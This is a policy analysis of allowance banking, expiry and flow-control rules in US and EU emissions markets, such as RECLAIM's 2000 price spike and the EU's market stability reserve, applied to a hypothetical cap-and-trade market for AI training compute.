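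RECLAIM allowances ran on two cycles, one from January to December and the other from July to June, according to South Coast AQMD's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001). The district, which ran the market, wanted to avoid the price swings that might follow if every allowance expired on the same day. It assigned each facility to one cycle at random, but a facility could use allowances from either cycle to cover emissions that occurred while those allowances were valid. For example, a refinery on the calendar-year cycle could cover its emissions from January to June 2000 with allowances that ran from July 1999 to June 2000.

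For several years, firms had far more allowances than they needed. In 1994 they left 14,813 tons' worth unused, 37 percent of the total, and in 1995 another 10,267 tons' worth. Allowances for the current year cost $26 a ton in 1994 and still only $451 in 1998, so few firms bought pollution controls, which took 18 to 36 months to install. But the cap fell every year, and by 1999 emissions had almost reached it.

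### The price spike of 2000

In the summer of 2000, a drought in the Northwest reduced the supply of hydropower, and California's newly deregulated electricity market ran short of power. Power companies restarted old boilers that had no pollution controls. They had received about 14 percent of the allowances for 2000 but made 67 percent of the purchases of allowances that expired that December.

| Trades | Price per ton of nitrogen oxides |
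|---|---|
| Allowances for 2000, sold in 1999 (average) | $4,284 |
| Allowances for 2000, sold January–October 2000 (average) | over $45,000 |
| Highest prices in 2000 | up to $90,000 |
| Peak in the first quarter of 2001 | $124,000 |
| Allowances for 2002, sold in the first quarter of 2003 (average) | under $2,000 |

The averages for 1999 and 2000 come from the district's report, although its cover letter gives the 2000 average as about $39,000. The $90,000 figure is the EPA's, and the last two rows are converted from per-pound prices that South Coast AQMD published in 2003.

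According to the EPA, demand for allowances was so insensitive to price because spare allowances were worthless at the end of the year, the penalty for having too few was severe, and firms could not install controls in time. Power companies could also pass the cost on to their customers, so they outbid other industries. Some factories shut down during the spike because they could earn more by selling their allowances than by producing anything. Misunderstandings could also affect the price. When one facility asked three brokers for quotes that summer, other traders overestimated demand.

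The price spike in RECLAIM's nitrogen-oxide market came from expiry combined with a falling cap, firms that had put off installing controls, and a sudden rise in demand. Because old allowances had expired, firms had no reserve to draw on. The program's sulfur-oxide market had the same expiry rule but no power plants, and prices there stayed fairly steady, so expiry alone does not explain the spike.

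Banking would have given firms a very large reserve. The surplus from 1994 and 1995 alone was about 25,000 tons, and the district had originally allocated only about 17,000 tons for 2000. With both the surplus and the allocation, firms could have got through the shortage easily, but they could also have emitted about two and a half times the year's quota. The EPA thought that banking in the early years would have delayed pollution controls even further and might have led to "a fatal failure" of the programme. It advised firms that wanted a reserve to save money instead and buy allowances when they needed them. That can work for one firm, but when every firm is short, more money only raises the price, because nobody can create more allowances for that year.

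In May 2001, the district removed power plants from the market. It required them to install pollution controls and pay $7.50 for each pound they emitted above their allocation, or $15,000 a ton. The fee worked like a price ceiling for the power plants, and the price for everyone else soon fell. Some of the people the EPA interviewed thought the district should have waited, since high prices were already leading firms to order controls. In the first serious shortage, the district had stopped holding the largest buyers to the cap, and a compute regulator could expect similar pressure if a shortage of allowances stopped a leading developer halfway through a training run.

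### Why a surplus that expires is worth nothing

The EU's carbon market began with a trial phase from 2005 to 2007. Firms could use allowances from this phase in any of the three years but not afterwards. The European Commission explains that governments had no reliable emissions data, so they set the first caps from estimates, and the caps turned out to be too high.

At first the price did not reflect this. According to Cooper, it began at around €7 a tonne and passed €30 in 2006. Ellerman and Joskow (2008), in *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective*, attribute the high price partly to a lack of sellers. Power companies were buying the allowances they needed, while many firms with a surplus were small and in no hurry to sell, or were in eastern European countries that had not yet set up the registries needed for trading.

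In late April 2006, several governments reported that emissions for 2005 were well below expectations. The allowance price fell from €30 on April 24 to €11.50 on May 2, according to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006). It partly recovered, then dropped from about €15 in September to almost nothing by March 2007, nine months before the first phase ended. Ifri, a French think tank, put it at less than 20 cents. Over the same months, allowances for the second phase, which began in 2008, stayed at around €20.

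The two prices could differ so much because an allowance for the first phase had only one use, which was to cover emissions before the end of 2007. If firms as a group had too few allowances, some would have to pay a fine of €40 a tonne. They would also still owe the missing allowance the next year, when it would cost about €20, so being short would cost about €60 in all. If firms as a group had too many, the last sellers would find no buyers and would accept almost any price. Near the end of the phase, therefore, ignoring interest,

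price ≈ probability of a shortage × cost of being short.

An allowance is worth about €30 if the chance of a shortage is 50 percent, €3 if it is 5 percent, and nothing once a surplus is certain. The size of the surplus hardly matters, because 1 percent overall would have been enough to bring the price to zero. Cooper puts the surplus at just over 5 percent in the 15 older member states and more than 20 percent in the ten that joined in 2004.

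If firms could have banked the surplus, each spare allowance would have replaced one from the second phase, so its price would have stayed close to €20. Alberola and Chevallier's *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions* found statistical evidence that decisions by France and Poland to ban banking contributed to the low prices. But banking would also have carried the governments' mistake into the second phase and loosened its cap. Expiry removed the surplus, but for several months firms could emit almost for free.

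### A laboratory test of banking

Many things changed at once in both markets, so neither shows the effect of banking alone. *Emissions variability in tradable permit markets with imperfect enforcement and banking* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested that effect in 16 laboratory sessions. In each session, eight students played firms and traded allowances for real money. The students could bank unused allowances in half the sessions, and in the other half the allowances expired after each period.

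The market received 32 allowances per period, which should have sold for about 90 experimental dollars each. The students traded for three minutes and chose how much to cut their emissions. The software then randomly raised or lowered each student's emissions by up to two units, and the students had two more minutes to trade. In half the sessions these shocks were independent. In the rest they were correlated, so that in any period either nobody's emissions rose or nobody's fell.

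| Average price change after the shocks (experimental dollars) | With banking | Without banking |
|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks | 6.18 | 17.56 |
| Correlated shocks | 10.50 | 27.63 |

Without banking, the price changed almost three times as much. Students sold off allowances that were about to become worthless when emissions were low, and few had any to spare when emissions were high. Correlated shocks seemed to make the swings larger, but with so few sessions the difference was not quite statistically significant.

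Banking also led to more cheating. The students reported their own emissions and faced random inspections. They were about 11 percent less likely to comply with banking, and average emissions exceeded 32 units in all eight sessions with banking and four of the eight without it. Saving an allowance only moves emissions from one period to another, so an average above 32 must come from violations. Cason and Gangadharan found the increase in cheating somewhat puzzling, because students could also cheat by selling too many allowances during a period. Their explanation is that a student who hid a unit of emissions at the end of a period could keep the allowance for later, which would have expired without banking.

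A compute market with banking would therefore need better audits than one without. In related theoretical work, Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon (2011) find that when firms can bank, raising the fine for holding too few allowances does little to prevent cheating, while the penalty for false reports matters much more.

### Expiry and large, irregular training runs

AI developers would find expiring allowances harder to manage than most polluters do, because a training run is a large project with an uncertain start date. Suppose two developers each receive 100 allowances a year. Each needs 40 in a year with only small experiments and 160 in a year with a major run. If their major runs fall in different years, they can trade, and neither needs to bank. But if both plan their runs for the second year, 120 allowances expire unused in the first year, and in the second the developers need 320 but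 only 200 exist. The price would drop to almost nothing in the first year, as in the EU in 2007, and jump in the second, as in Los Angeles in 2000.

The main case for banking in a compute market is that developers' plans could easily coincide, since new chips become available to many of them at about the same time and a rival's release can hurry everyone. With saved allowances, both developers could carry out their runs without using more than 400 over the two years. A regulator that fears surges would object that they would use 320 in the second year, 60 percent above the quota. Expiry prevents this surge by holding each year's use to 200 allowances, which also causes the shortage. Without a per-run ceiling, though, one developer could still buy all 200 for a single run.

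Expiry could also lead developers to use compute that they would otherwise have saved. The firms in Los Angeles let 25,000 tons' worth of allowances lapse in two years because pollution is a by-product and they gained nothing from producing more. Compute, however, is useful. A developer with 60 spare allowances in November and no buyers would pay only for electricity and chip time, so it might train a model for longer than planned or try experiments that it would normally reject. Few developers would pay for computation with no value unless the regulator based next year's allocation on this year's use, as under Bornstein and Bedi's formula. A developer might then run training just to protect its quota.

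Overlapping cycles would make the expiry dates less abrupt. Suppose a market issues 100 allowances a year, half valid from January to December and half from July to June. Only 50 expire at a time, and a developer whose run slips from December to February can still use the ones that last until June. But the annual limit would be looser, because firms could use 150 allowances in one calendar year: the 50 issued for that year, 50 from the cycle that ends in June and 50 from the cycle that starts in July.

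On the other hand, overlapping cycles reduce how much firms can use in a burst around New Year. If all allowances followed the calendar year, firms could use one year's 100 from October to December and the next year's 100 from January to March, or 200 in six months. With two cycles, they could use at most 150 in those six months.

A short grace period would add less. If last year's allowances remained valid through January, a run delayed by a few weeks could still use them, and the extra use could not exceed one month of the available chips' capacity. With chips capable of 240 units a year, that is 20 units, so the year's total could reach at most 120 units. The regulator would need dated records of use to enforce either rule.

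Giving firms more time after the year ends to buy allowances for what they have already used is a weaker measure, because it helps a firm that has miscounted but not one that cannot find a seller. South Coast AQMD listed this among its options in 2001, but its staff did not recommend it.

None of these measures would help much in a shortage that lasts all year. RECLAIM already had overlapping cycles in 2000, and power companies made 60 percent of the purchases of allowances expiring in June and 67 percent of those expiring in December. In a shortage that long, developers would need saved allowances or a regulator willing to sell extra ones.

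## Limits on using saved allowances: summer smog markets in the eastern United States

A regulator can also let firms save allowances but penalize them for using many at once. States in the northeastern US adopted such a rule in 1999, in a market for the nitrogen oxides that help form ozone, the main harmful gas in summer smog. Ozone builds up on hot days, and a clean summer does not make up for a smoggy one. The states feared a surge in emissions, much like a compute surge. Power companies could save many allowances over several cool summers, when people used less air conditioning, and then use them all in one hot summer, when ozone was already at its worst.

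### How flow control worked

The market covered power plants and other large combustion sources in nine states and the District of Columbia, all members of the Ozone Transport Commission, which was created in 1990 to help the region meet federal smog standards. Each allowance covered one ton of nitrogen oxides emitted between May and September. *NOx Trading Programs*, an EPA summary, puts the cap at 219,000 tons in 1999, less than half of the 490,000 tons emitted in 1990.

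Firms could save as many allowances as they liked, but the states added a rule called progressive flow control, which EPA's *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004) explains in detail. After each summer, EPA added up all the saved allowances in the region. If they came to no more than 10 percent of the regional budget, each one would cover a full ton the next summer. If they came to more, only part of each firm's savings kept its full value:

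share at full value = 0.10 × regional budget ÷ bank.

Each of the rest covered half a ton, so a firm had to surrender two of them for every ton it emitted. The states chose 10 percent after estimating how much extra fossil-fuel power the region might need if nuclear plants broke down.

In EPA's example, the budget is 300,000 tons and firms have saved 35,000 allowances. The share at full value is 30,000 ÷ 35,000, or 86 percent. A plant with 1,000 saved allowances can use 860 of them for a ton each and the other 140 for half a ton each, which covers 930 tons.

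For the whole market, the 35,000 saved allowances would cover 32,500 tons. Flow control makes a surge in emissions more expensive but does not limit its size. If firms had instead saved 300,000 allowances, a full year's budget, they could still use them to emit 165,000 tons on top of that summer's new allowances, which would put total emissions 55 percent above the budget.

The discount applied only when a firm surrendered its saved allowances, so the firm could sell them or keep them for a later summer without losing any value to it. A firm could avoid part of the discount by buying other firms' saved allowances, because EPA applied the percentage to every saved allowance in an account when it settled that account. In the example, a plant that wanted to cover 1,000 tons at full value could buy about 165 more saved allowances and still have 165 left over. Companies with several plants could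 shift saved allowances between them for the same reason. Across the whole region, though, saved allowances could never cover more than 30,000 tons at full value.

### Four summers of results

| Summer | Saved allowances at full value | Allowances surrendered two for one | Bank after the summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | not in force | | 43,585 |
| 2000 | 50% | 1,822 | 60,589 |
| 2001 | 36% | 9,874 | 78,746 |
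| 2002 | 27% | 14,809 | 94,163 |

The bank started large because states had given firms extra allowances for cutting emissions in 1997 and 1998. It then more than doubled, and by the end of 2002 it exceeded 40 percent of a year's budget.

Even so, emissions stayed below the budget every summer. In 2001, according to the *2001 OTC NOX Budget Program Compliance Report*, firms surrendered 183,283 allowances to cover their emissions and another 4,833 because of flow control, together about 91 percent of that year's new allowances. The surge that the states had feared never came, but EPA does not credit flow control for this, because too much else in the market was changing. Firms as a group never needed their saved allowances, so we cannot tell from these summers how well a two-for-one charge works when many firms have a strong incentive to use their savings at once.

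A 50 percent discount does little to discourage firms from using allowances that they would otherwise lose. Firms surrendered 26,505 allowances at half value even though the market had plenty of new ones, but about 90 percent of those surrendered would soon have become worthless. A larger federal market was due to replace the northeastern one in 2003, and the states planned to retire all the old allowances. EPA provided about 25,000 new ones, which most states shared out in proportion to firms' savings. But no state counted allowances from 1999, Pennsylvania also excluded those from 2000, and Maryland ignored savings. A firm with allowances that didn't count could surrender two of them for a ton and keep a newer one that still had value. By the end of 2002, only 566 allowances from 1999 remained.

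The other 2,600 or so made up less than 0.5 percent of allowances surrendered over the three summers. Firms could usually have done better by trading, because saved allowances sold for only about $150 to $250 less than new ones. If a new allowance cost $1,000, a firm could sell two saved ones for $750 to $850 each, buy the new one and keep $500 to $700. But the typical transaction involved only six allowances, and EPA suspects that many firms did not think trading was worth the trouble.

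### Objections to flow control

Flow control made saving riskier because the value of a firm's allowances depended partly on how much other firms saved, which it didn't know when it made its own decision. EPA announced the percentage for the coming summer in advance, but nobody could be sure what an allowance would be worth two or three years later. EPA replied that the market had adjusted. Traders had worked out a discount for saved allowances, firms had kept saving, and several brokers described trading as "active" and "vibrant".

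The charge also seemed to fall more heavily on small firms, which had less experience with trading and no other plants to share saved allowances with. Industrial plants produced nearly 6 percent of emissions but accounted for about a quarter of those 2,600 allowances. EPA thought the problem was limited because only seven of the 39 industrial plants had surrendered allowances under the charge, and only two had surrendered more than 100.

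The objection most relevant to giant training runs is that flow control applied to a whole summer, while smog depends on individual days. When the temperature reaches 100°F, a power plant is likely to run at full capacity whatever its allowances are worth. EPA answered that limiting the summer's total emissions also lowers the peaks. At the plants with daily records, both average and peak daily emissions were about 30 percent lower in 2002 than in 1997 and 1998. Most of the reductions came from controls on coal plants that ran all the time, so emissions also fell on the worst days. If short peaks remained a problem in some places, states could restrict particular plants directly.

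EPA kept flow control in the larger market, the NOx Budget Trading Program, where it could apply from 2005. The agency had considered limiting how many allowances each plant could save, or calculating a separate discount for each plant, but it preferred a regional rule because this preserved more of the incentive to cut emissions early. According to EPA (2015), a plant that ran short lost three of the next year's allowances for each missing ton, so surrendering two saved allowances per ton under flow control was still the better choice. When the program ended, EPA transferred the saved allowances to the successor program in January 2009.

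### How large the discount should be

A regulator could choose a trading ratio other than two for one. *Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions* works out the best ratio for pollutants whose harm is immediate, cumulative, or both. The ratio is meant to make firms take account of the harm caused by moving a unit of emissions from one year to another.

Suppose a saved allowance covers R units next year. Firms will save until

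price this year = R × price next year ÷ (1 + interest rate).

For firms to time their emissions well, the price in each year should equal the harm from one more unit in that year. If the harm happens immediately, replacing prices with harm gives

R = (1 + interest rate) × harm this year ÷ harm next year.

If a unit does the same harm in both years and the interest rate is 5 percent, R is 1.05, the ratio Kling and Rubin proposed. If a unit does twice as much harm next year, R is about 0.53. The two-for-one rule is therefore roughly right if an extra ton in the summer when firms use their saved allowances does twice as much harm as a ton in the summer when they saved them.

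For a gas that accumulates, the best ratio is usually close to 1, because emitting a year later avoids only a year of harm:

R = 1 + (harm done this year ÷ discounted harm from a unit emitted next year) − share that decays in a year.

If this year's harm is 2 percent of the discounted harm from a unit emitted next year, and 1 percent of the gas decays each year, R is 1.01.

With a fast-acting pollutant, the harm from an extra unit can depend on how many other units firms emit at the same time. The more allowances firms save, the more dangerous it becomes to use them all at once, so the ratio should fall as the bank grows. Flow control does this, but it uses the size of the bank to predict emissions, and a large bank does no harm in a summer when nobody draws on it. Between 2000 and 2002, firms incurred the charge even though emissions were below the budget. EPA admitted that this could make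 the rule's effects "somewhat arbitrary".

A discount also affects how much firms save. In the two-year market described earlier, each firm saves 40 allowances with free banking and uses 140 in the second year. Under flow control with the same 10 percent threshold, each firm would save about 25 and use about 117. If every saved allowance lost half its value, each firm would save about 7 and use about 103. Both rules also reduce total use slightly, because some of the saved allowances' value disappears.

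### Charging for high emissions instead of large savings

EPA's Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, which took effect in 2015, ties the extra surrender requirement to a state's emissions rather than to the use of saved allowances. Each state has an emissions budget and a variation limit, which allows for hot weather, power-plant breakdowns and other differences between years. For summer nitrogen oxides, the limit is 21 percent of the budget. As long as a state's total stays below 121 percent of its budget, its firms surrender one allowance per ton, whether new, saved or bought from another state. If the total goes higher, the firms responsible must surrender two extra allowances for each ton above that level.

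For example, a state with a budget of 10,000 tons can emit up to 12,100 before its firms owe extra allowances. If it emits 13,000, its firms surrender the usual 13,000 allowances plus another 1,800, so each of the 900 tons above the limit requires three allowances.

Unlike flow control, this charge does not affect saved allowances until firms emit too much. It also applies when firms cover a surge in emissions with purchased allowances. Without it, a state's power plants could buy enough allowances elsewhere to carry on as before, even though the Clean Air Act requires each upwind state to stop its own pollution from making it harder for other states to meet the standard. The disadvantage is that a firm cannot know during the summer whether other plants will push the state over its limit, so it may discover only afterwards that its emissions cost more than it expected.

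### Exchanging old allowances for fewer new ones

EPA has also reduced the bank of saved allowances when moving firms into a stricter market. In 2017, it gave firms one new allowance in exchange for several old ones. It did so again in 2021, at an expected rate of about eight to one, according to the consultancy MJB&A. Firms could ask to convert more of their old allowances at 18 to one.

For the 2023 exchange, EPA (2023) did not choose a rate directly. It set a target for the number of new allowances, and the rate followed:

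old allowances per new one = old allowances held ÷ target.

The target was at least 21 percent of the 2024 budgets of the states joining the market, scaled down because they would join partway through the summer. If those budgets total 50,000 tons and half the summer remains, a 21 percent target is 5,250 allowances, and firms holding 42,000 old allowances get one new allowance for every eight. The exchange also covered general accounts, which are not tied to a particular plant, so a firm could not avoid it by moving its allowances there.

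Firms that expect such an exchange have a reason to use their allowances early. Suppose a new allowance will cost $2,400 and eight old allowances will be exchanged for one new one. An old allowance is then worth $300 to a firm that keeps it. A plant that pays more than $300 a ton to run its pollution controls would do better to switch them off and use its old allowances before the exchange. A regulator could prevent this by announcing the exchange at the last moment, but firms that had saved in good faith would lose most of their savings, and after one or two such surprises few firms would save much.

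### Shrinking the bank every year

The Good Neighbor Plan, which EPA issued in March 2023 for 23 states, would have made the reduction routine. Every year, EPA would have compared the bank with 21 percent of the next year's budgets. If the bank was larger, each account would have kept only

share kept = 0.21 × next year's budget ÷ bank.

Synapse Energy Economics (2023), a consultancy that gave evidence in the court case, offers a deliberately extreme example in which firms have saved 1,000 allowances, the next budget is 100, and the firms keep 21 in total. The formula resembles the one for flow control, but this rule cancels all allowances above the limit, even if their owners had no plans to use them that year.

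Power companies and utility regulators warned that the draft plan might force too many plants to close and threaten the electricity supply. The EPA responded by letting firms bank more allowances through 2030, Utility Dive reports.

The rules differ most when the bank is large. Suppose a single state receives 100 new allowances a year and its firms use all the allowances they have in one summer:

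| Allowances saved | Emissions with free banking | With flow control | With three-for-one surrender above 121 | With the bank cut to 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 115 | 120 | 120 |
| 40 | 140 | 125 | 127 | 121 |
| 100 | 200 | 155 | 147 | 121 |
| 300 | 400 | 255 | 214 | 121 |

Each additional ton of emissions takes two more saved allowances under flow control, and three under the Cross-State rule once emissions pass the limit. Only shrinking the stock of saved allowances each year stops the total emissions allowed from rising further.

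Shrinking also encourages firms to save more than they can keep. Because each firm keeps the same percentage of its savings, a firm that saves more gets a larger share of a fixed total, at the expense of the others. In the two-year market, each firm would save about 28 allowances, although the regulator would let it keep only 21. Because every firm would save the extra 7, none would gain a larger share. Fixed limits for each firm would avoid this waste, but a firm that had reached its limit would gain nothing from cutting its emissions further unless it could sell the spare allowances.

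### The Good Neighbor Plan in court

In February 2023, EPA rejected 21 states' plans for dealing with pollution that crossed their borders. Several states challenged EPA's decisions, and federal appeals courts put some of those decisions on hold. EPA then suspended the Good Neighbor Plan in 12 of the 23 states it covered.

In June 2024, the Supreme Court suspended the plan for the challengers in the remaining states as well. The vote was 5 to 4, according to ABA Journal's *SCOTUS blocks EPA's 'downwind' air-quality initiative*. EPA had chosen pollution controls that it considered cost-effective for the 23 states together. The majority thought EPA had probably failed to explain why the same controls would still make sense if some states dropped out, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court blocks EPA's cross-state air pollution plan* (2024). The decision was not based on the limits on banking.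 That autumn, EPA suspended the plan in the 11 states where it had still applied.

EPA tried to supply the missing explanation in December 2024, but the Trump administration took office the next month and announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the plan. In April, the appeals court in Washington paused the case. According to statements released in May (D.C. Circuit, 2025), EPA was reviewing its rules to reflect the new administration's priorities.

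In January 2026, EPA proposed to approve eight states' own plans as the first stage of rolling back the Good Neighbor Plan, which EPA's *Proposed Approval of State Plans to Address Cross-State Transport* (2026) calls "deeply flawed". Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's tracker *Air Transport Rules*, with entries up to July 2026, lists the plan as slated for rollback. Power plants must still meet obligations under older Cross-State rules, according to EPA's *Interstate Transport for the 2015 Ozone NAAQS*. The courts halted the Good Neighbor Plan so early that there is no long record of how firms respond when a regulator shrinks the bank every year.

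### The same rules for compute

Flow control would work much the same way for compute. Once the total number of saved allowances passed a threshold, some of them would cover only half their usual FLOP.

Under a variation limit, developers would surrender three allowances for each unit of compute above 121 percent of the year's quota. If the limit applied to all developers together, none of them could be sure how many allowances a large run would require until the year was over. A separate limit for each developer, set relative to its own allocation, would be easier to plan around. But a developer that used a rival's spare allowances to exceed its own limit would then have to surrender extra allowances, even if total use stayed within the quota. That would be an advantage for a regulator worried about the largest training run, because it would discourage one developer from collecting everyone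 else's allowances.

Algorithmic progress gives regulators of a compute market a reason, which smog regulators lack, to exchange old allowances for fewer new ones. To offset progress at the rate cited earlier, a doubling every nine months, an allowance would need to lose about 60 percent of its FLOP each year. A regulator could publish this schedule years ahead without encouraging developers to rush, because an allowance's effective compute would stay the same over time. A one-time exchange at eight to one would be riskier if developers knew about it in advance. They would have plenty of valuable ways to use their allowances before the deadline, so the rule could cause the surge it was meant to prevent.

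Shrinking the bank of saved allowances each year would suit a cap meant to limit the pace of progress, because it firmly limits total use in any year. If the bank could hold no more than 21 percent of the next quota, developers could use at most 121 percent of that quota in the year. One developer could still buy the entire bank. A limit on each developer's own savings, like the one EPA considered for power plants, would prevent this if the regulator counted subsidiaries and close partners as one firm.

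An international market would also need rules for countries that leave. If a country withdrew, its developers might still hold saved allowances. They could sell these to developers in the remaining countries, which could then use more compute than their own quotas allowed. The treaty could cancel a country's saved allowances when it withdrew, but developers in a country that seemed likely to leave would then hurry to use or sell theirs before it did.

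EPA's argument that a lower total also reduces the peaks is weaker for compute. Pollution controls on a coal plant reduce its emissions every day, including the worst days, but a developer with a smaller quota can cancel its minor projects and use the whole quota on one run. The Good Neighbor Plan dealt with short peaks separately, through "backstop daily emissions rates" for individual generating units (EPA 2023). The closest equivalent for compute is a per-run ceiling.

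## The EU's market stability reserve

The smog rules reduced the value of saved allowances or cancelled some of them. The EU takes a gentler approach in its carbon market, leaving firms' savings alone and auctioning fewer new allowances when firms have saved too many. Since 2019 it has put the withheld allowances into its market stability reserve. It also cancels allowances when the reserve gets too full, so it no longer fixes the total number in advance.

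### How the surplus built up

The recession that began in 2008 cut industrial output and therefore emissions, but the number of allowances stayed the same. Firms could also cover their emissions with international credits bought from emissions-cutting projects in developing countries. By the end of 2012 they had used about 1.1 billion of these credits and had 1.75 billion unused allowances, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). Each credit a firm used let it save an allowance, so the credits could account for well over half of the surplus. The EU let firms carry the whole surplus forward, and it soon passed two billion allowances, more than a year's emissions.

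The market was still keeping emissions under the cap. But critics said it had failed because prices were too low to encourage cuts and too volatile to guide long-term investment, as Hepburn, Acworth and colleagues (2016) explain in *The economics of the EU ETS market stability reserve*. The price of an allowance fell below €10 in 2012 and averaged €5.80 from 2013 to mid-2017, according to Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021) in *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox*.

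Unlike in 2007, the price did not fall to zero, because firms could keep their allowances until the shrinking cap made them scarce. Suppose traders in 2012 expected an allowance to cost €20 in 2030. At 5 percent interest, they would pay about €8.30 for one. If they wanted a 10 percent return, because politicians might change the rules, they would pay only €3.60.

The EU first tried to raise the price by delaying auctions. It held back 900 million allowances between 2014 and 2016, Clean Energy Wire (2019) reports, but planned to release them later. Gerlagh and colleagues argue that this failed because the total number of allowances stayed the same, as Schennach's model would predict for a market with free banking.

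The reserve that the EU agreed to create in 2015 had the same weakness, since every allowance it took in would eventually return to the market. In 2018, before the reserve started operating, the EU therefore decided that, from 2023, any allowances in the reserve above the number auctioned the year before would become invalid. The EU later replaced this limit with a fixed one of 400 million allowances.

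### The formula

The Commission calculates the surplus on December 31 of each year:

surplus = allowances issued outside the reserve + international credits used − emissions − voluntary cancellations.

The calculation covers everything since 2008. The result determines how many allowances the EU withholds or releases over 12 months, starting the following September.

| Surplus (million allowances) | Change in auctions over 12 months |
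|---|---|
| Above 1,096 | EU withholds 24% of the surplus |
| 833 to 1,096 | EU withholds the surplus minus 833 million |
| 400 to 833 | No change |
| Below 400 | EU releases 100 million from the reserve |

The 1,096 million threshold prevents a sudden jump in the number of allowances withheld, because 24 percent of 1,096 million is 263 million, which is also the difference between 1,096 million and 833 million. Under the original rule, the EU withheld a percentage of the whole surplus whenever it exceeded 833 million. At 24 percent, it would have withheld 200 million allowances at a surplus of 834 million and none at 832 million. The lower threshold still has a jump, because the EU releases 100 million allowances at a surplus of 399 million and none at 401 million.

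The official figures for the end of 2025 show how the calculation works:

| Item | Million allowances |
|---|---|
| Saved from 2008–2012 | 1,749.5 |
| Given to firms free, 2013–2025 | 9,229.7 |
| Auctioned, 2013–2025 | 8,779.4 |
| Sold to fund low-carbon projects, and other items | 337.0 |
| International credits used, 2013–2020 | 497.2 |
| Emissions, 2013–2025 | −19,568.6 |
| Voluntary cancellations | −0.7 |
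| **Surplus on December 31, 2025** | **1,023.5** |

The surplus was 190.5 million allowances above the 833 million threshold, so the EU is withholding 190.5 million allowances between September 2026 and August 2027, one twelfth each month. It takes them from governments' auctions, in proportion to each country's share. A year earlier, the surplus was 1,148 million and the EU withheld 24 percent of it, or 275.5 million. Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) notes that this was the first time the surplus had fallen below the higher threshold at which the calculation changes.

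After cancellations at the start of 2025, the reserve held 400 million allowances. It took in another 270 million that year but again held 400 million on January 1, 2026, so the EU had cancelled the extra 270 million.

The formula responds slowly. An allowance that a firm left unused in January 2025 first counted in the surplus that December and first affected auctions in September 2026, 20 months after the firm saved it.

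### The effect on savings and prices

Firms had 1,654 million saved allowances at the end of 2018, just before the reserve opened, and 38 percent fewer at the end of 2025. The reserve took in far more than the amount of this decline. By the end of 2024, the EU had cancelled 3.2 billion allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*, and the reserve still held 400 million. About 1.6 billion of this 3.6 billion total came from the delayed auctions and from allowances that the EU had never handed out, and the other two billion or so came from auctions after 2018.

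If the EU had auctioned those two billion and emissions had stayed the same, firms would have had more than three billion saved allowances by the end of 2024. This estimate overstates the reserve's effect, because a larger supply would have lowered the price and led firms to emit more. The EU also brought shipping and aviation into the calculation in 2024, so earlier figures are not fully comparable with later ones.

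The price rose steadily through most of 2018 and reached about €20 in the last quarter. The timing suggests that cancellation helped raise it, and Gerlagh and colleagues built their model on that assumption. They chose starting prices for 2019 of €21 with the reserve and €7.50 without it to match the market before and after the reform, so the difference between the two does not measure the reserve's effect. The cap was also due to start falling faster after 2020, which gave traders another reason to expect scarcity.

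In an interview that April, the economist Grischa Perino called the new rules "ludicrously complicated" and largely ineffective, and suggested a minimum price instead, according to the University of Hamburg's *Emissions trading* (2018). Gerlagh and colleagues cite a 2018 projection that 3.3 billion allowances would be cancelled by 2030, but the EU had almost reached that total by the end of 2024. One reason cancellation was faster than projected is that the EU kept the share withheld at 24 percent in 2024 instead of lowering it to 12 percent as planned.

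### How cancellation changes the cap

Under a fixed cap, a country that closes a coal plant does not reduce total emissions, because other firms buy the allowances that the plant would have used. Economists call this the waterbed effect. Perino (2018) pointed out in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed* that cancellation changes this, because the long-term cap now depends on what happens in the market.

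Suppose a coal plant closes and firms save the 100 allowances it would have used. The surplus is 100 larger, so the EU withholds 24 more allowances the next year. It withholds 18 of the remaining 76 the year after, and 14 more the year after that. After three years, the reserve has taken in 56 more allowances than it otherwise would have, and if it is already full, the EU cancels them. Perino calculated that a one-ton cut in 2018 would lower total emissions by 0.4 to 0.8 tons, depending on how long the reserve went on taking in allowances. When the surplus is between 833 million and 1,096 million, as it is now, the EU instead withholds one more allowance for every extra one that firms save.

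Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2023), in *Understanding overlapping policies*, describe the resulting market as a complex hybrid rather than an ordinary fixed-cap system. Total emissions depend partly on when firms emit. An allowance used straight away never adds to the surplus, while one saved for ten years can lead the EU to cancel others.

Gerlagh and colleagues showed that this can also work in reverse. If firms expect to need fewer allowances in the future, they save fewer now. The reserve then takes in fewer and the EU cancels fewer, so total emissions can rise. In their model with two periods,

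total emissions = allowances planned for both periods − share cancelled × bank.

In the two-year market described earlier, each firm saves 40 of its 100 allowances. Suppose the regulator now cancels one of next year's allowances for every two that firms save.

| | Saved per firm | Cancelled per firm | Total use per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in demand | 52.5 | 26.25 | 173.75 |
| Demand falls by 16 in year 1 | 63.5 | 31.75 | 168.25 |
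| Firms expect demand to fall by 16 in year 2 | 42.5 | 21.25 | 178.75 |

Without the reserve, total use would be 200 in every row. With it, a fall in demand in the first year reduces total use by 5.5, but an expected fall in the second year raises it by 5. Gerlagh and colleagues call the second result a green paradox, because a policy meant to reduce future emissions can increase the total.

The example also shows that a reserve can encourage firms to save. Each firm saves 52.5 allowances instead of 40 because it expects the cancellations to make next year's allowances scarcer and more expensive. One firm's savings hardly affect next year's auction, so it has little reason to save less. Even with the extra savings, each firm uses about 126 allowances in the second year, compared with 140 under free banking.

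In their simulation of the EU market, a policy announced and started in 2020 that cut demand by a million tons that year lowered total emissions by 970,000 tons. If the government announced the policy in 2020 but it took effect in 2048 or later, total emissions rose by 860,000 tons. The size of the increase depends on the strong assumption, which the three economists acknowledge, that firms foresee the market perfectly for decades. Firms that plan only a few years ahead would react less to a policy for 2048. A cut that takes firms by surprise does not raise emissions.

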